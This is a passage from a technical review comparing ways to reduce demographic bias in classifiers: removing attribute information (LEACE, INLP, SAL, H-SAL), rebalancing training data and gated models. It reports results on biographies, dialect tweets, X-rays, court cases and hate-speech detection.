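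They then tested a variant that equalises the averages within each diagnosis, much as INLP's within-class probes try to do, and the linear classifier kept an AUROC of 0.865. An attacker who knew the diagnosis detected the tube about equally well after either edit (0.771 after LEACE and 0.767 after the variant). LEACE reduced the classifier's accuracy more than the variant did, and it made the tube harder to predict across the whole dataset but no harder among patients with the same diagnosis. On pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, the variant helped mainly where the correlation was strong, and its average advantage over all 85 pairs was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

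Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE, which keeps the covariance with the task label, on versions of Bias in Bios with increasingly strong links between gender and being a professor. The test biographies had no such link. As the link in the training data grew stronger, SPLINCE kept higher accuracy than LEACE or SAL, both overall and for the combination of gender and label with the lowest accuracy. The researchers retrained the last layer with regularisation. Without regularisation, the three methods would have led to the same predictions. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers.

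The differences are larger when the last layer isn't retrained. Holstege and colleagues measured how much a language model's choice between "he" and "she" depends on stereotypes, as with "plumber", and on facts, as with "waitress". In Llama 2 (7B), each additional unit on a scale of factual maleness multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7. All three removal methods eliminated most of the dependence on stereotypes, but they also changed this factor, to 5.9 with SAL, 12.1 with LEACE and 24.3 with SPLINCE. SAL therefore removed much of the factual signal, LEACE removed less, and SPLINCE also distorted the signal, by strengthening it.

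### Estimating the cost in advance

The formula of He and colleagues needs only statistics from the original vectors, so it can estimate the loss before removal. Across the face attributes, its average error was about 0.003 in predicting the part of the AUROC loss that comes from comparing people in different groups. On the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146 for that part, and the actual loss was 0.128. The estimate applies to linear classifiers that predict yes-or-no labels after LEACE or a similar method, so for biographies a practitioner would have to treat each profession as a separate yes-or-no question. It greatly overestimates the loss for nonlinear classifiers and for the within-diagnosis variant, neither of which has to equalise the groups' overall average scores.

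## Removal compared with rebalancing and with using the attribute openly

Removal usually lowers accuracy when the attribute and the task label are correlated. Whether that loss in accuracy is justified depends on how reliably reducing leakage narrows the gaps between groups, and on whether other methods narrow them just as well. Two alternatives leave the attribute in the representation. Rebalancing changes how much each training example counts, and a gated model takes the attribute as an input.

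### Eight methods on the same data

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared these approaches on the dialect tweets and on Bias in Bios. They trained two layers on top of a frozen encoder, DeepMoji for the tweets and BERT for the biographies. They tested eight methods and ran each five times. The training tweets had 80% skew but the test tweets were balanced, so relying on dialect lowered test accuracy. The researchers measured leakage with a nonlinear attacker trained on the last hidden layer.

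One of the eight is a classifier with no intervention. Four aim to remove the attribute: INLP, a set of three diverse adversaries, and two contrastive methods that Shen and colleagues designed. Contrastive training draws texts with the same task label together in the representation, and these two methods also penalise the encoder when texts from the same group cluster together. One version applies this penalty across all texts, and the other applies it only among texts with the same task label. FairBatch adjusts how often each group appears in training to reduce the gaps in the classifier's predictions. A group-weighted loss penalises differences between the groups' average losses. The gated model receives the attribute and trains on balanced data.

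In the table, fairness is 100 minus the root mean square TPR gap in percentage points. The other figures are percentages.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Fairness | Leakage | Biographies: accuracy | Fairness | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 72.3 | 61.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 98.0 |
| INLP | 73.3 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 82.3 | 88.6 | 97.6 |
| Three diverse adversaries | 75.6 | 90.4 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
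| Contrastive, all texts | 75.8 | 88.1 | 54.2 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 76.3 |
| Contrastive, within labels | 74.1 | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| FairBatch | 75.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 82.2 | 89.5 | 98.0 |
| Group-weighted loss | 75.2 | 90.1 | 85.7 | 81.7 | 88.4 | 97.2 |
| Gated model | 76.2 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 90.4 | 100.0 |

The attacker always recovered race from the gated model, as expected when race is an input. Yet the model's gap on tweets was 9.9 points, compared with 38.8 without intervention and 9.6 with the adversaries. FairBatch narrowed the gap to 9.4 points without reducing leakage. INLP narrowed it to 14.4 points. Leakage fell by only about one point with INLP, because INLP removes linear information and the attacker was nonlinear.

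On the biographies, by contrast, the contrastive penalty on all texts cut leakage by 22 points, more than any other method, but did not narrow the gap. The gap went from 14.9 to 15.7 points, a change within the variation between runs. Shen and colleagues suspected that contrastive training works poorly with many classes, and tested this on subsets of the biographies. The same method had one of the best combinations of accuracy and fairness with two professions and the worst with eight.

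McNamara and colleagues proved a bound on the demographic parity gap that helps explain why leakage predicts so little here. At 78.8% leakage, the level left after adversarial training on tweets, the bound still allows a gap of up to 58 points. At 54.2%, it limits the gap to about 8 points, but it does not apply to the TPR gap. At the leakage levels that most methods reach, the gap depends mainly on how much the final layer uses the attribute.

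### How much the correlation figures prove

Shen and colleagues also calculated the correlation between low leakage and small gaps, which is positive if methods with less leakage tended to have smaller gaps. It was 0.072 on tweets and −0.222 on biographies. For this, they fitted a normal distribution to each method's five runs and drew 20,000 samples from each of five families of methods.

The evidence comes from only eight methods, however many samples are drawn. If we treat the methods as independent observations, a correlation of 0.072 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.67 to 0.74. The result also depends heavily on which methods are included. Using the table's averages and counting each method once, the correlation is 0.10 on tweets and −0.58 on biographies. Leaving out the untreated classifier changes the tweet figure to −0.22, and leaving out the two contrastive methods changes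 the biography figure to 0.34.

The leakage scores are also uncertain. Shen and colleagues measured them with one attacker design and describe them as lower bounds. They tested other designs only on the untreated classifier, where the scores of nonlinear attackers differed by less than a point on tweets. Akbari and colleagues found that training against leakage can leave an attribute in a form that is harder for a network to learn from, so the 54.2% for contrastive training may be too low.

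A correlation across methods also does not show what happens when a single method removes more information. In the experiments by Akbari and colleagues on tweets with 80% skew, removing more information about race narrowed the TPR gap until the last stage, so leakage can be a useful guide when adjusting one method. The individual counterexamples in the table are stronger evidence than the correlations, and they show that leakage alone is not enough to infer the size of a gap.

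### Newer tests, mostly outside text

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested removal on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They hid the attribute either across the whole dataset or only among people with the same label. In the main experiments, they deleted half of one group's positive examples to make the groups' base rates differ more.

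On Dutch, one of the tabular datasets, hiding the attribute across all people lowered the best attacker's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.52. The parity gap shrank from 0.30 to 0.01, but the equalised-odds gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and AUROC on the target task fell from 0.90 to 0.71. Hiding the attribute only among people with the same label leaked more, with the best attacker's AUROC at 0.68, but the equalised-odds gap was only 0.03 and the task AUROC was 0.89.

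Hiding the attribute from everyone widened the equalised-odds gap in four of the seven tasks and narrowed it in the other three, which included both X-ray tasks. Hiding it within labels narrowed the gap in every task but one, in which one group had fewer than 80 examples with one of the labels. These results fit the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds when base rates differ, although deleting examples had exaggerated that difference. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits from removal because their methods left much of the attribute in place.

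Another advantage of within-label hiding, which they prove, is that the attribute stays hidden within labels even if the base rates change after training, as long as each group's members with a given label stay the same. Hiding across the whole dataset can fail after such a change, because the mix of labels in each group is different. In their test, the parity gap of a model trained with equal base rates rose from 0.02 to 0.19 as the base rates moved apart.

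An experiment on images supports rebalancing. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that balanced training left about as much leakage as skewed training but gave substantially higher worst-group accuracy.

Two theoretical results seem to contradict these experiments. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (2026) considers a direction in the representation with correlation r to a two-valued attribute. The groups' averages along this direction differ by |r|σ/√(p(1 − p)), where σ is the standard deviation along it and p is one group's share of the data. When the groups are the same size and r = 0.8, the averages differ by 1.6 standard deviations, so someone could build a classifier with at least that disparity. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026), which studies audio models, proves under certain assumptions that the average disparity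 of randomly drawn linear classifiers grows with leakage.

These theorems concern the worst possible classifier and an average over random ones, while Shen and colleagues measured classifiers trained for a particular task, most of them with steps to limit gaps between groups. Both theorems are also about differences in average output, which can arise from base rates alone. The theorems matter most to people who publish representations and cannot control what others train on them.

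### Words about a group and words by a group

*On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) uses a thought experiment to argue that biased associations in a language model, such as a strong link between "he" and "doctor", can be independent of whether the model serves some users worse than others. Such associations are often taken as a sign that it will.

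Suppose southerners in some country use "northern" as an insult. A sentiment classifier trained on messages from the whole country learns to treat the word as negative. If its developers make the word neutral to be fair to northerners, the classifier will misclassify southerners' complaints that contain it. Its accuracy on northerners' messages will not change, because northerners never use the word.

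Correcting how a model represents a group improves accuracy for that group only if its members use the relevant words more often or differently than other people do. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and cite evidence against it. On Chinese social media, for example, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user is a young woman. Changing how a model represents those names would mainly affect young women's posts, not the singers'. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, since members of the group they refer to use them differently.

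The paper also compared 13 language models on three measures of the association between gender and occupations. For each model, it measured how much better the guesses for missing words matched men's choices than women's. The two kinds of measure showed no consistent relationship. RoBERTa-base had one of the strongest associations by one measure and the smallest gender gap by another. This experiment is less persuasive than the thought experiment because the association measures disagreed with one another, the paper reports only the sign of each correlation, and the gap in first-guess accuracy was under two percentage points for every model. The experiment also did not measure leakage. But it raises the practical question of whether removing gender from text is meant to protect the people the text describes or the people who wrote it.

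### How rebalancing works

Rebalancing weakens the link between attribute and label in the training data, so using the attribute improves the classifier's predictions less. For example, a set of 100,000 tweets with 80% skew has 40,000 happy and 10,000 sad tweets in African-American English, and 10,000 happy and 40,000 sad tweets in Standard American English. Down-sampling keeps 10,000 tweets from each of these four groups and discards the other 60,000. Reweighting keeps all the tweets but gives less weight to each one in the larger groups.

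Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, give an example with label y and group g the weight

n_y / (G · n_{y,g}),

where n_y is the number of examples with that label, n_{y,g} is the number that also belong to the group, and G is the number of groups. Each happy tweet in African-American English gets a weight of 50,000 / (2 × 40,000) = 0.625, and each one in Standard American English gets 2.5. The two dialects then contribute equally to what the classifier learns about happy tweets. This bears directly on the TPR gap, because the usual loss on happy tweets is low when the classifier gives "happy" a high probability. Lowering a group's average loss therefore tends to raise its TPR.

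It matters which quantities are balanced. Han and colleagues tried three options on the biographies.

| What is balanced | Method | Training biographies | Accuracy | TPR gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 257,000 | 82.3% | 16.0 |
| Gender overall | Down-sampling | 237,000 | 82.1% | 15.9 |
| Gender within each profession | Down-sampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 9.7 |
| Gender within each profession | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 13.9 |
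| All combinations of gender and profession | Down-sampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 10.9 |
| All combinations of gender and profession | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 7.4 |

Balancing gender overall barely changed the gap, because most nurses were still women and most surgeons were still men. Down-sampling to make every combination of gender and profession equally common left only 5,000 biographies, because the training data had just 88 female rappers and every other combination had to be cut to that number. Balancing within each profession gave the best compromise. The better result from down-sampling is puzzling, because reweighting pursues the same objective with more data. The down-sampled set is also oddly small. By Shen and colleagues' published counts, equal numbers of men and women within each profession would leave about 192,000 biographies, so a less drastic cut might have reduced accuracy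 less.

On tweets, balanced training took 0.8 times as long as ordinary training, while training with diverse adversaries took 109 times as long. Balanced training reduced the gap from 31.0 to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0%. The diverse adversaries reduced the gap further, to 18.5 points, and raised accuracy to 74.5%.

The results of comparisons like this depend on how carefully researchers tune each method. INLP widened the gap on tweets to 33.8 points in this study, but narrowed it to 14.4 in a later comparison by Shen and colleagues, which used the same corpus and had an overlapping team. Han and colleagues acknowledge that both INLP and the diverse adversaries do better with more tuning. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

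### Why a model that receives the attribute can have a small gap

The gated model has a shared encoder that processes every text and an additional encoder for each group. For a tweet in African-American English, the final classifier combines the outputs of the shared encoder and the encoder for that dialect.

Han and colleagues found that without balanced training, the gated model had a gap of 65.2 points on tweets, twice that of an ordinary classifier, and its accuracy fell to 64.8%. With balanced training, the gap was 13.8 points and accuracy was 74.9%, both better than with balancing alone. An ordinary network with even more parameters still had a gap of 20.9 points after balancing, so the gated model's larger size does not explain the improvement.

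Bayes' rule explains why balancing makes such a difference. For a text from a given group,

odds of "happy" = (evidence from the wording) × (base-rate odds).

The evidence from the wording measures how much more likely the group is to write this text when happy than when sad. The base-rate odds are the group's ratio of happy to sad tweets in the training data, which at 80% skew is 4 to 1 for African-American English and 1 to 4 for Standard American English.

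Suppose a tweet's wording is twice as likely in a happy tweet as in a sad one, in both African-American English and Standard American English. If the base-rate odds of "happy" are 4 to 1 in African-American English and 1 to 4 in Standard American English, the wording raises them to 8 to 1 and 1 to 2. The model therefore labels the first tweet happy and the second sad, although the wording is equally strong evidence in both. After balancing, the base-rate odds are 1 to 1 in both dialects, so the wording raises them to 2 to 1 and the model labels both tweets happy.

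Knowing the dialect is still useful after balancing, because the same word can express praise in one dialect and complaint in the other. A classifier can learn this difference only if it can detect the dialect, as the gated model can. On the biographies, adding the gate to balancing reduced the gap only from 9.7 points to 9.2, perhaps because men's and women's biographies describe a profession in similar words.

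The gated model needs each person's attribute to make a prediction. If the attribute is unknown, the model can average the outputs of the group encoders. Han and colleagues also tried mixing the encoders unevenly, with proportions chosen on development data. Without balanced training, this cut the gap on tweets to 7.1 points at 73.5% accuracy. The chosen mix processed tweets from one dialect almost entirely with the other dialect's encoder. This mix offsets the skew in training, but it still requires the attribute and would be hard to justify to the people affected.

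### What each method needs

All these methods need task labels to train the final classifier and some test data with attribute labels to measure the gaps. The table lists only what the fairness step requires.

| Method | Task labels | Attribute labels in training | Attribute at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP with probes trained on all labels together | No | Yes | No |
| INLP with probes trained within each label | Yes | Yes | No |
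| LEACE, mean projection, SAL | No | Yes | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rebalancing and group-weighted losses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gated model with balanced training | Yes | Yes | Yes, or an average over groups |
| Transfer from another dataset | Yes | Only in the other dataset | No |
| H-SAL | No | No, but needs self-descriptions | No |

Attribute labels are often the hardest to get, partly because privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR restrict their collection. In *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the attribute on another dataset where labels exist. They then train the target classifier so that its hidden layer is as independent as possible of that network's hidden layer. This requires an attribute predictor that works on the new texts, and the attackers in Barrett and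 colleagues' experiments mostly failed on new texts.

### Using self-descriptions instead of attribute labels

H-SAL, which Shao and colleagues published in June 2026 with their Stack Exchange benchmark, uses the profiles that people write about themselves. It works like SAL but replaces each attribute label with a vector h that encodes the author's profile, and computes

Ω = (1/n) · Σ x hᵀ,

where x is the representation of an answer and n is the number of answers. A singular value decomposition of Ω finds the directions in x that covary most with the profiles, and H-SAL projects out the top 50. It needs the profiles only to find these directions, not to make predictions.

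H-SAL assumes that whatever links answers to profiles also links answers to the protected attribute. Shao and colleagues prove a version of this for correlations that are all non-negative. If answers and profiles have correlation a, and profiles and the attribute have correlation b, then answers and the attribute have a correlation of at least ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). With a and b both at 0.9, this minimum is 0.62. With both at 0.7, it is slightly below zero and guarantees nothing, so the case for H-SAL rests mainly on experiments.

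The benchmark's task is to predict whether users rated an answer as helpful, meaning it scored at least 2 or 3, depending on the community. It covers four Stack Exchange communities and five attributes: country, gender, reputation, engagement and clusters of similar display names. Gender labels come from matching display names to lists of baby names, so they are rough. The table shows results for five of the twenty community-attribute combinations, averaged over BERT, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Mistral 7B. Each cell gives accuracy, with the gap in percentage points in brackets.

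| Community and attribute | No removal | SAL with attribute labels | H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, country | 67.4% (11.5) | 66.8% (3.4) | 65.1% (2.0) |
| Mathematics, country | 61.0% (9.7) | 60.9% (7.1) | 57.1% (4.2) |
| Stack Overflow, reputation | 69.2% (8.6) | 68.4% (0.2) | 67.5% (0.3) |
| English, engagement | 63.6% (9.6) | 62.2% (3.6) | 61.7% (6.5) |
| SuperUser, gender | 58.8% (11.6) | 59.1% (11.6) | 58.1% (10.4) |

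H-SAL left a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of the 20 combinations, the same gap in two and a larger one in five. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 points. Half the answers in each test set are helpful, so guessing would score 50%, and these losses are larger when measured against the classifier's advantage over guessing. When H-SAL removed country information on Mathematics, the classifier lost more than a third of that advantage. Profiles also mention qualifications and jobs, so the deleted directions may include signs of expertise that legitimately help to predict a good answer.

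Some of H-SAL's lead over SAL comes from removing more directions, since SAL normally removes only as many as the attribute labels can identify. For display names on SuperUser, SAL left a gap of 4.4 points and H-SAL left 2.9, but SAL reached 2.7 when it too removed 50 directions. Removing 50 random directions left the gap at 4.3.

The gender results are too uncertain to show an improvement. The SuperUser test set has only 376 answers with gender labels, and the 95% interval for the gap was 4.7–22.3 points before removal and 4.2–21.5 after H-SAL. The gap for country on Stack Overflow clearly shrank, with the interval moving from 10.5–12.7 points to 1.5–3.5.

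### Which method fits which situation

Balanced training is a sensible starting point for an organisation that trains its own classifier for one task and has both task and protected-attribute labels. It takes little extra work and is easy to explain, and Han and colleagues found that adding it to INLP or to diverse adversaries reduced the gaps further. If some combinations of the two labels are very rare, a group-weighted loss avoids discarding most of the data. With either method, the organisation should check the TPR of each group separately.

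A gated model is worth trying when groups express the same thing in different words and using the attribute is lawful and acceptable, as in sentiment analysis across dialects. An employer who believes gender should play no part in hiring would have to reject a gated model even if it left only a small gap between groups.

Removal is the better choice when hiding the attribute is a goal in itself, or when the people who produce the representations do not know how others will use them. Rebalancing cannot replace it in these cases, since FairBatch and the group-weighted loss left leakage almost unchanged. When nobody can retrain the existing classifier, LEACE can edit its input vectors with little disruption. Where attribute labels are missing but people have written profiles, H-SAL is an option, though checking whether it worked still requires collecting enough labelled test examples.

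## Whether disadvantaged groups become better served

The gap between groups can narrow without either group gaining, so telling whether the worse-served group is better off requires each group's results before and after removal. Researchers who publish these results report losses for both groups more often than gains for the worse-served group. Removal does sometimes improve results, often for people with a rare combination of label and attribute, such as male yoga teachers.

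### Biographies, one profession at a time

In *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (2023), Zhu, Stureborg and Fain tested four methods on Bias in Bios. They required that the gender the classifier initially served worse do no worse afterwards, and that the gap between genders shrink substantially. A stricter version also required that the other gender do no worse.

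The first of the four methods applies INLP to BERT's vectors. The second enforces equal opportunity by bringing the two genders' true positive rates (TPRs) closer together. The third trains a separate classifier for each gender. The fourth adds copies of the training biographies with the gendered words swapped, so that "she is happy" also appears as "he is happy". A logistic regression predicted the profession, and the table gives averages over five runs of each method.

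| | No intervention | Equal opportunity | Separate classifiers | Swapped copies | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.89% | 72.81% | 79.87% | 79.79% | 78.14% |
| TPR gap (points) | 15.65 | 11.98 | 15.61 | 14.15 | 12.11 |
| TPR, women | 80.58% | 73.35% | 80.57% | 80.56% | 78.90% |
| TPR, men | 78.70% | 71.41% | 78.67% | 78.51% | 76.77% |

All four methods narrowed the gap and lowered the TPR of both genders, though separate classifiers and swapped copies lowered it by at most 0.2 points. The original classifier had served men slightly worse than women overall, and every method lowered the men's rate, so none met the first condition. INLP lowered the women's overall rate by 1.7 points and the men's by 1.9, which widened the difference between them from 1.9 to 2.1 points. The gap in the table still shrank because it gives every profession the same weight.

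The results for individual professions are more varied. INLP lowered the true positive rate for both genders in 15 professions, raised it for both in seven, and raised it only for the worse-served gender in the other six.

| Profession | TPR, women | TPR, men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 36.1% → 42.6% | 62.4% → 58.3% | 26.2 → 15.6 |
| Yoga teacher | 67.6% → 69.9% | 43.4% → 57.2% | 24.2 → 12.7 |
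| Paralegal | 35.3% → 43.4% | 6.5% → 18.4% | 28.8 → 25.0 |
| Teacher | 59.0% → 51.5% | 45.4% → 40.6% | 13.6 → 10.9 |
| Nurse | 80.5% → 75.5% | 70.4% → 67.7% | 10.1 → 7.9 |
| Pastor | 55.8% → 51.2% | 62.1% → 47.5% | 6.3 → 3.6 |
| Physician | 95.2% → 94.8% | 78.5% → 74.6% | 16.8 → 20.2 |

The gap widened in four professions (architect, dentist, physician and professor), or 14%. Zhu and colleagues' table and the profession-level figures both give this share, although their discussion puts it at more than a third. The higher figure fits the other three methods, which each widened the gap in 39% of professions. INLP met the two basic conditions in 12 professions and the stricter version in six.

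INLP looks like a modest success if every profession counts equally. The worse-served gender gained 1.7 points on average, while the better-served one lost 2.4. The gains came mostly in professions with large initial gaps. The worse-served gender gained in eight of the 13 professions with an initial gap above ten points, compared with five of the other 15. But many of these professions are small, while both male and female professors, who together make up almost a third of the biographies, lost about a point. Zhu and colleagues found that INLP's success rate dropped sharply when they weighted professions by the number of people in them.

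Some of the gains may also be due to chance. The TPR for female surgeons rose by 6.5 points on average, but its standard deviation across the five runs was 9.4 points. The gap between male and female surgeons had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, because the two rates rose and fell together from run to run. INLP narrowed this gap reliably, but a single run could still leave the classifier worse at recognising female surgeons. The gain for male yoga teachers is clearer, at 13.8 points with a standard deviation of 5.3. For male paralegals, the percentages fit a test group of just 62 men, of whom the original classifier recognised four.

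Among surgeons, the equal-opportunity method narrowed the gap in TPR between men and women from 26.2 points to 3.3, mostly by levelling down. The men's TPR fell from 62.4% to 40.2%, while the women's rose only from 36.1% to 36.9%.

The two conditions also have a weakness, because a method can avoid harm by doing almost nothing. Separate classifiers met the conditions more often than the other methods but left the overall gap practically unchanged. Zhu and colleagues accept this and treat the conditions as a minimum requirement, not a way to rank methods. Swapped copies seem to offer the better trade-off on these figures, since they achieved about two-fifths of INLP's reduction in the gap with much smaller losses.

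### The gain for rare combinations

The best evidence that removal helps anyone comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained classifiers on tweets with 80% skew and tested them on a balanced set. In the training tweets, the rare combinations were sad tweets in African-American English and happy tweets in Standard American English.

As before, let c be the accuracy on common combinations and r the accuracy on rare ones, and assume that the TPR gap, c − r, is the same for happy and sad tweets. On balanced test data, overall accuracy is (c + r)/2, so

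r = accuracy − gap/2 and c = accuracy + gap/2.

Without intervention, accuracy was 72.3% and the gap was 38.8 points, so r = 72.3 − 19.4 = 52.9%, barely better than guessing. The last two columns of the table give the resulting accuracy for each dialect, first on balanced tweets and then on tweets as skewed as the training data.

| Method | Common combinations | Rare combinations | Each dialect, balanced | Each dialect, 80% skew |
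|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 91.7% | 52.9% | 72.3% | 83.9% |
| INLP | 80.5% | 66.1% | 73.3% | 77.6% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 80.4% | 70.8% | 75.6% | 78.5% |

By this estimate, INLP raised accuracy on the rare combinations by 13 points and adversarial training raised it by 18, while each lowered accuracy on the common combinations by 11. The estimate assumes that the gap was the same for happy and sad tweets, which affects the size of the gain but not its direction. The published gap is a root mean square over the two classes, so in the extreme case one class had the whole gap and the other had none. Even then, accuracy on the rare combinations would have been at most 58.6% before INLP and at least 66.1% after it, provided that the untreated classifier did not favour the rare combinations in either class.

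Each dialect gains much less overall than its rare tweets do. Half of the test tweets in African-American English are happy, and the classifier became worse at recognising those but better at recognising the other half, which are sad. Under the equal-gap assumption, the two changes almost completely offset each other with INLP, leaving a gain of one point for each dialect. On tweets with 80% skew, accuracy falls by about six points for both dialects. INLP benefits a dialect only if fewer than about 54% of its tweets are common combinations of dialect and sentiment, while the limit for adversarial training is about 61%.

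The gain also depends on how well the removal works. The earlier estimate from the original INLP experiments, at the same skew, was a gain of only 7 points on rare combinations and a loss of 23 points on common ones. The gain is also possible without removing protected-attribute information. The same calculation puts FairBatch at about 70% on the rare combinations, although it did not reduce leakage.

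### When removal can make a group better off

The biographies and the tweets differ in how the test data relate to the training data. Jones and colleagues showed why this difference matters in an analysis presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They split an input into features that come from the condition to be predicted and features that come from the protected attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call a dataset biased if the attribute features still help to predict the label once the condition features are known.

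Their proof uses this definition to show that removal cannot be both effective and harmless when the test data resemble the training data. Removal can be effective only if the training data are biased, but it does harm if the test data are biased too.

In Bias in Bios, the training and test biographies come from the same pool, and the theorem predicts what Zhu and colleagues found overall. The theorem doesn't rule out gains in particular professions, because it concerns the total information about the label. A classifier can lose some of that information and still make fewer mistakes about male yoga teachers. In the balanced tweets, by contrast, dialect predicted sentiment in training but not in the test, so a classifier that stopped relying on dialect could improve for both groups.

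An encoder trained on too little data may pick up useless attribute features, which violates the proof's idealised assumption. Jones and colleagues accept that removing attribute information might then help by narrowing what the model can learn, but they doubt that this matters much for large models trained on large datasets.

Their experiments compared ordinary and adversarial training on eleven pairings of a medical image dataset with an attribute such as sex, age or race. When training and test images came from the same source, neither group gained noticeably in any pairing, and some groups did worse. They also corrupted the training data by blurring, deleting or mislabelling half of one group's positive cases. Removing the attribute information helped that group only when the cases were blurred and the attribute was easy to predict. When the attribute was hard to predict, removal made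 results substantially worse for both groups, probably because the encoder could not separate traces of the attribute from signs of the disease.

Deleting cases from the image data and skewing the tweets both change how common a label is in each group, but removing group information brought little benefit on the images. The strength of the bias may explain the difference. Deleting half of one group's positive cases halves the odds of a positive label in that group, whereas at 80% skew the odds that a tweet is happy are 16 times as high in one dialect as in the other. It may also matter that dialect is very easy to predict from text. These explanations are guesses, because none of these experiments varied both the strength of the bias and how easily the group can be predicted on the same data.

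An evaluator needs test data without the bias to show that removal will help, but Jones and colleagues point out that anyone who had such data could train on it instead. A small balanced test set partly solves this problem, because testing takes far fewer examples than training.

### Adversarial training on court cases

Most of the evidence on adversarial training comes from tweets that researchers balanced or skewed on purpose. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) tested it on legal texts without balancing or skewing them. The tasks were to predict which human-rights articles a state had violated (European Court of Human Rights), the subject of a case (US Supreme Court), whether an appeal succeeds (Swiss Federal Supreme Court) and the severity of a crime (Chinese criminal courts). The test cases were always more recent than the training cases.

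Each group's score is its macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The table gives the worst-served group's score under ordinary training, training on batches with equal numbers from each group, and training on those balanced batches with an adversary added. The spread is the standard deviation of scores across groups.

| Court and attribute | Worst group: ordinary | Balanced batches | Adversary | Spread: ordinary | Adversary |
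|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European, defendant state | 44.9 | 48.9 | 47.9 | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| European, applicant's gender | 54.4 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| European, applicant's age | 46.2 | 48.7 | 40.6 | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| US, type of respondent | 70.8 | 70.9 | 53.1 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| US, direction of decision | 76.6 | 76.0 | 40.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Swiss, language | 65.0 | 61.7 | 59.0 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Swiss, area of law | 56.9 | 55.5 | 50.0 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
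| Swiss, region | 63.9 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Chinese, defendant's gender | 60.1 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Chinese, region | 56.4 | 55.9 | 50.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The adversarial version lowered the worst group's score for nine of the ten attributes compared with ordinary training. The exception was the defendant state, which separates cases against Central and Eastern European countries from the rest, but the gain there came from the balanced batches. Balanced batches alone raised the score to 48.9, and adding the adversary lowered it to 47.9. Compared with balanced batches alone, the adversary lowered the worst group's score for all ten attributes.

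A measure of spread can be misleading, as in the US cases. When the attribute was the direction of the decision (liberal or conservative), the spread halved, but the average score fell from 78.1 to 41.0. Training had probably gone wrong, as it did for Elazar and Goldberg when they made the adversary too strong. Chalkidis and colleagues do not report how much attribute information the adversary removed, and a better-tuned one might have done less damage. Several of the attributes, such as the area of law, are also not demographic.

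Training that targeted the worst group directly did better, though not consistently. Group DRO, which gives more weight to the groups that currently have the highest loss, raised the worst group's score for four of the ten attributes and lowered it for the other six. The score rose by 4.9 points for defendant state and by the same amount for Swiss language.

### Hate speech and dialect

Hate-speech detectors often flag harmless tweets in African-American English, partly because the people who labelled the training data did the same. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained an encoder to detect abuse and to reduce an adversary to guessing the dialect at random. They measured the false positive rate, which suits the task because a false positive can silence someone who did nothing wrong. They trained one model on a dataset of 100,000 labelled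 tweets and another on a dataset of 25,000. They tested each model on tweets in the dialect from its own dataset's test portion, and on 20,000 more, which they assumed were harmless, from the dialect corpus by Blodgett and colleagues.

| Training data | Tested on | Wrongly flagged as offensive | Wrongly flagged as hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tweets | Same dataset | 20.9% → 17.7% | 3.2% → 2.6% |
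| 100,000 tweets | Dialect corpus | 16.4% → 14.3% | 5.0% → 4.5% |
| 25,000 tweets | Same dataset | 38.3% → 42.6% | 0.7% → 2.1% |
| 25,000 tweets | Dialect corpus | 23.7% → 24.3% | 0.3% → 0.8% |

With the larger training set, speakers of the dialect were clearly better off in one respect, though overall accuracy fell by about one point. With the smaller set, false alarms increased. Xia and colleagues suggest that the test was unrepresentative, because annotators had marked 97% of the dialect tweets in that dataset as toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones. Chance could explain a four-point change among 49 tweets, but false alarms also rose among the 20,000 from the other corpus. The extreme correlation between dialect and toxicity labels in the training data seems a more likely cause. If nearly every tweet in a dialect is labeled toxic, an encoder can hardly remove information about the dialect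 without also removing information about toxicity.

The study doesn't report false positive rates for other dialects, so it cannot show whether the gap narrowed. It also doesn't report how much abuse the new detector missed in each dialect. A detector that flags fewer tweets of every kind would also have a lower false positive rate, but it might protect people who receive abuse in African-American English less than before.

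### Clinical notes

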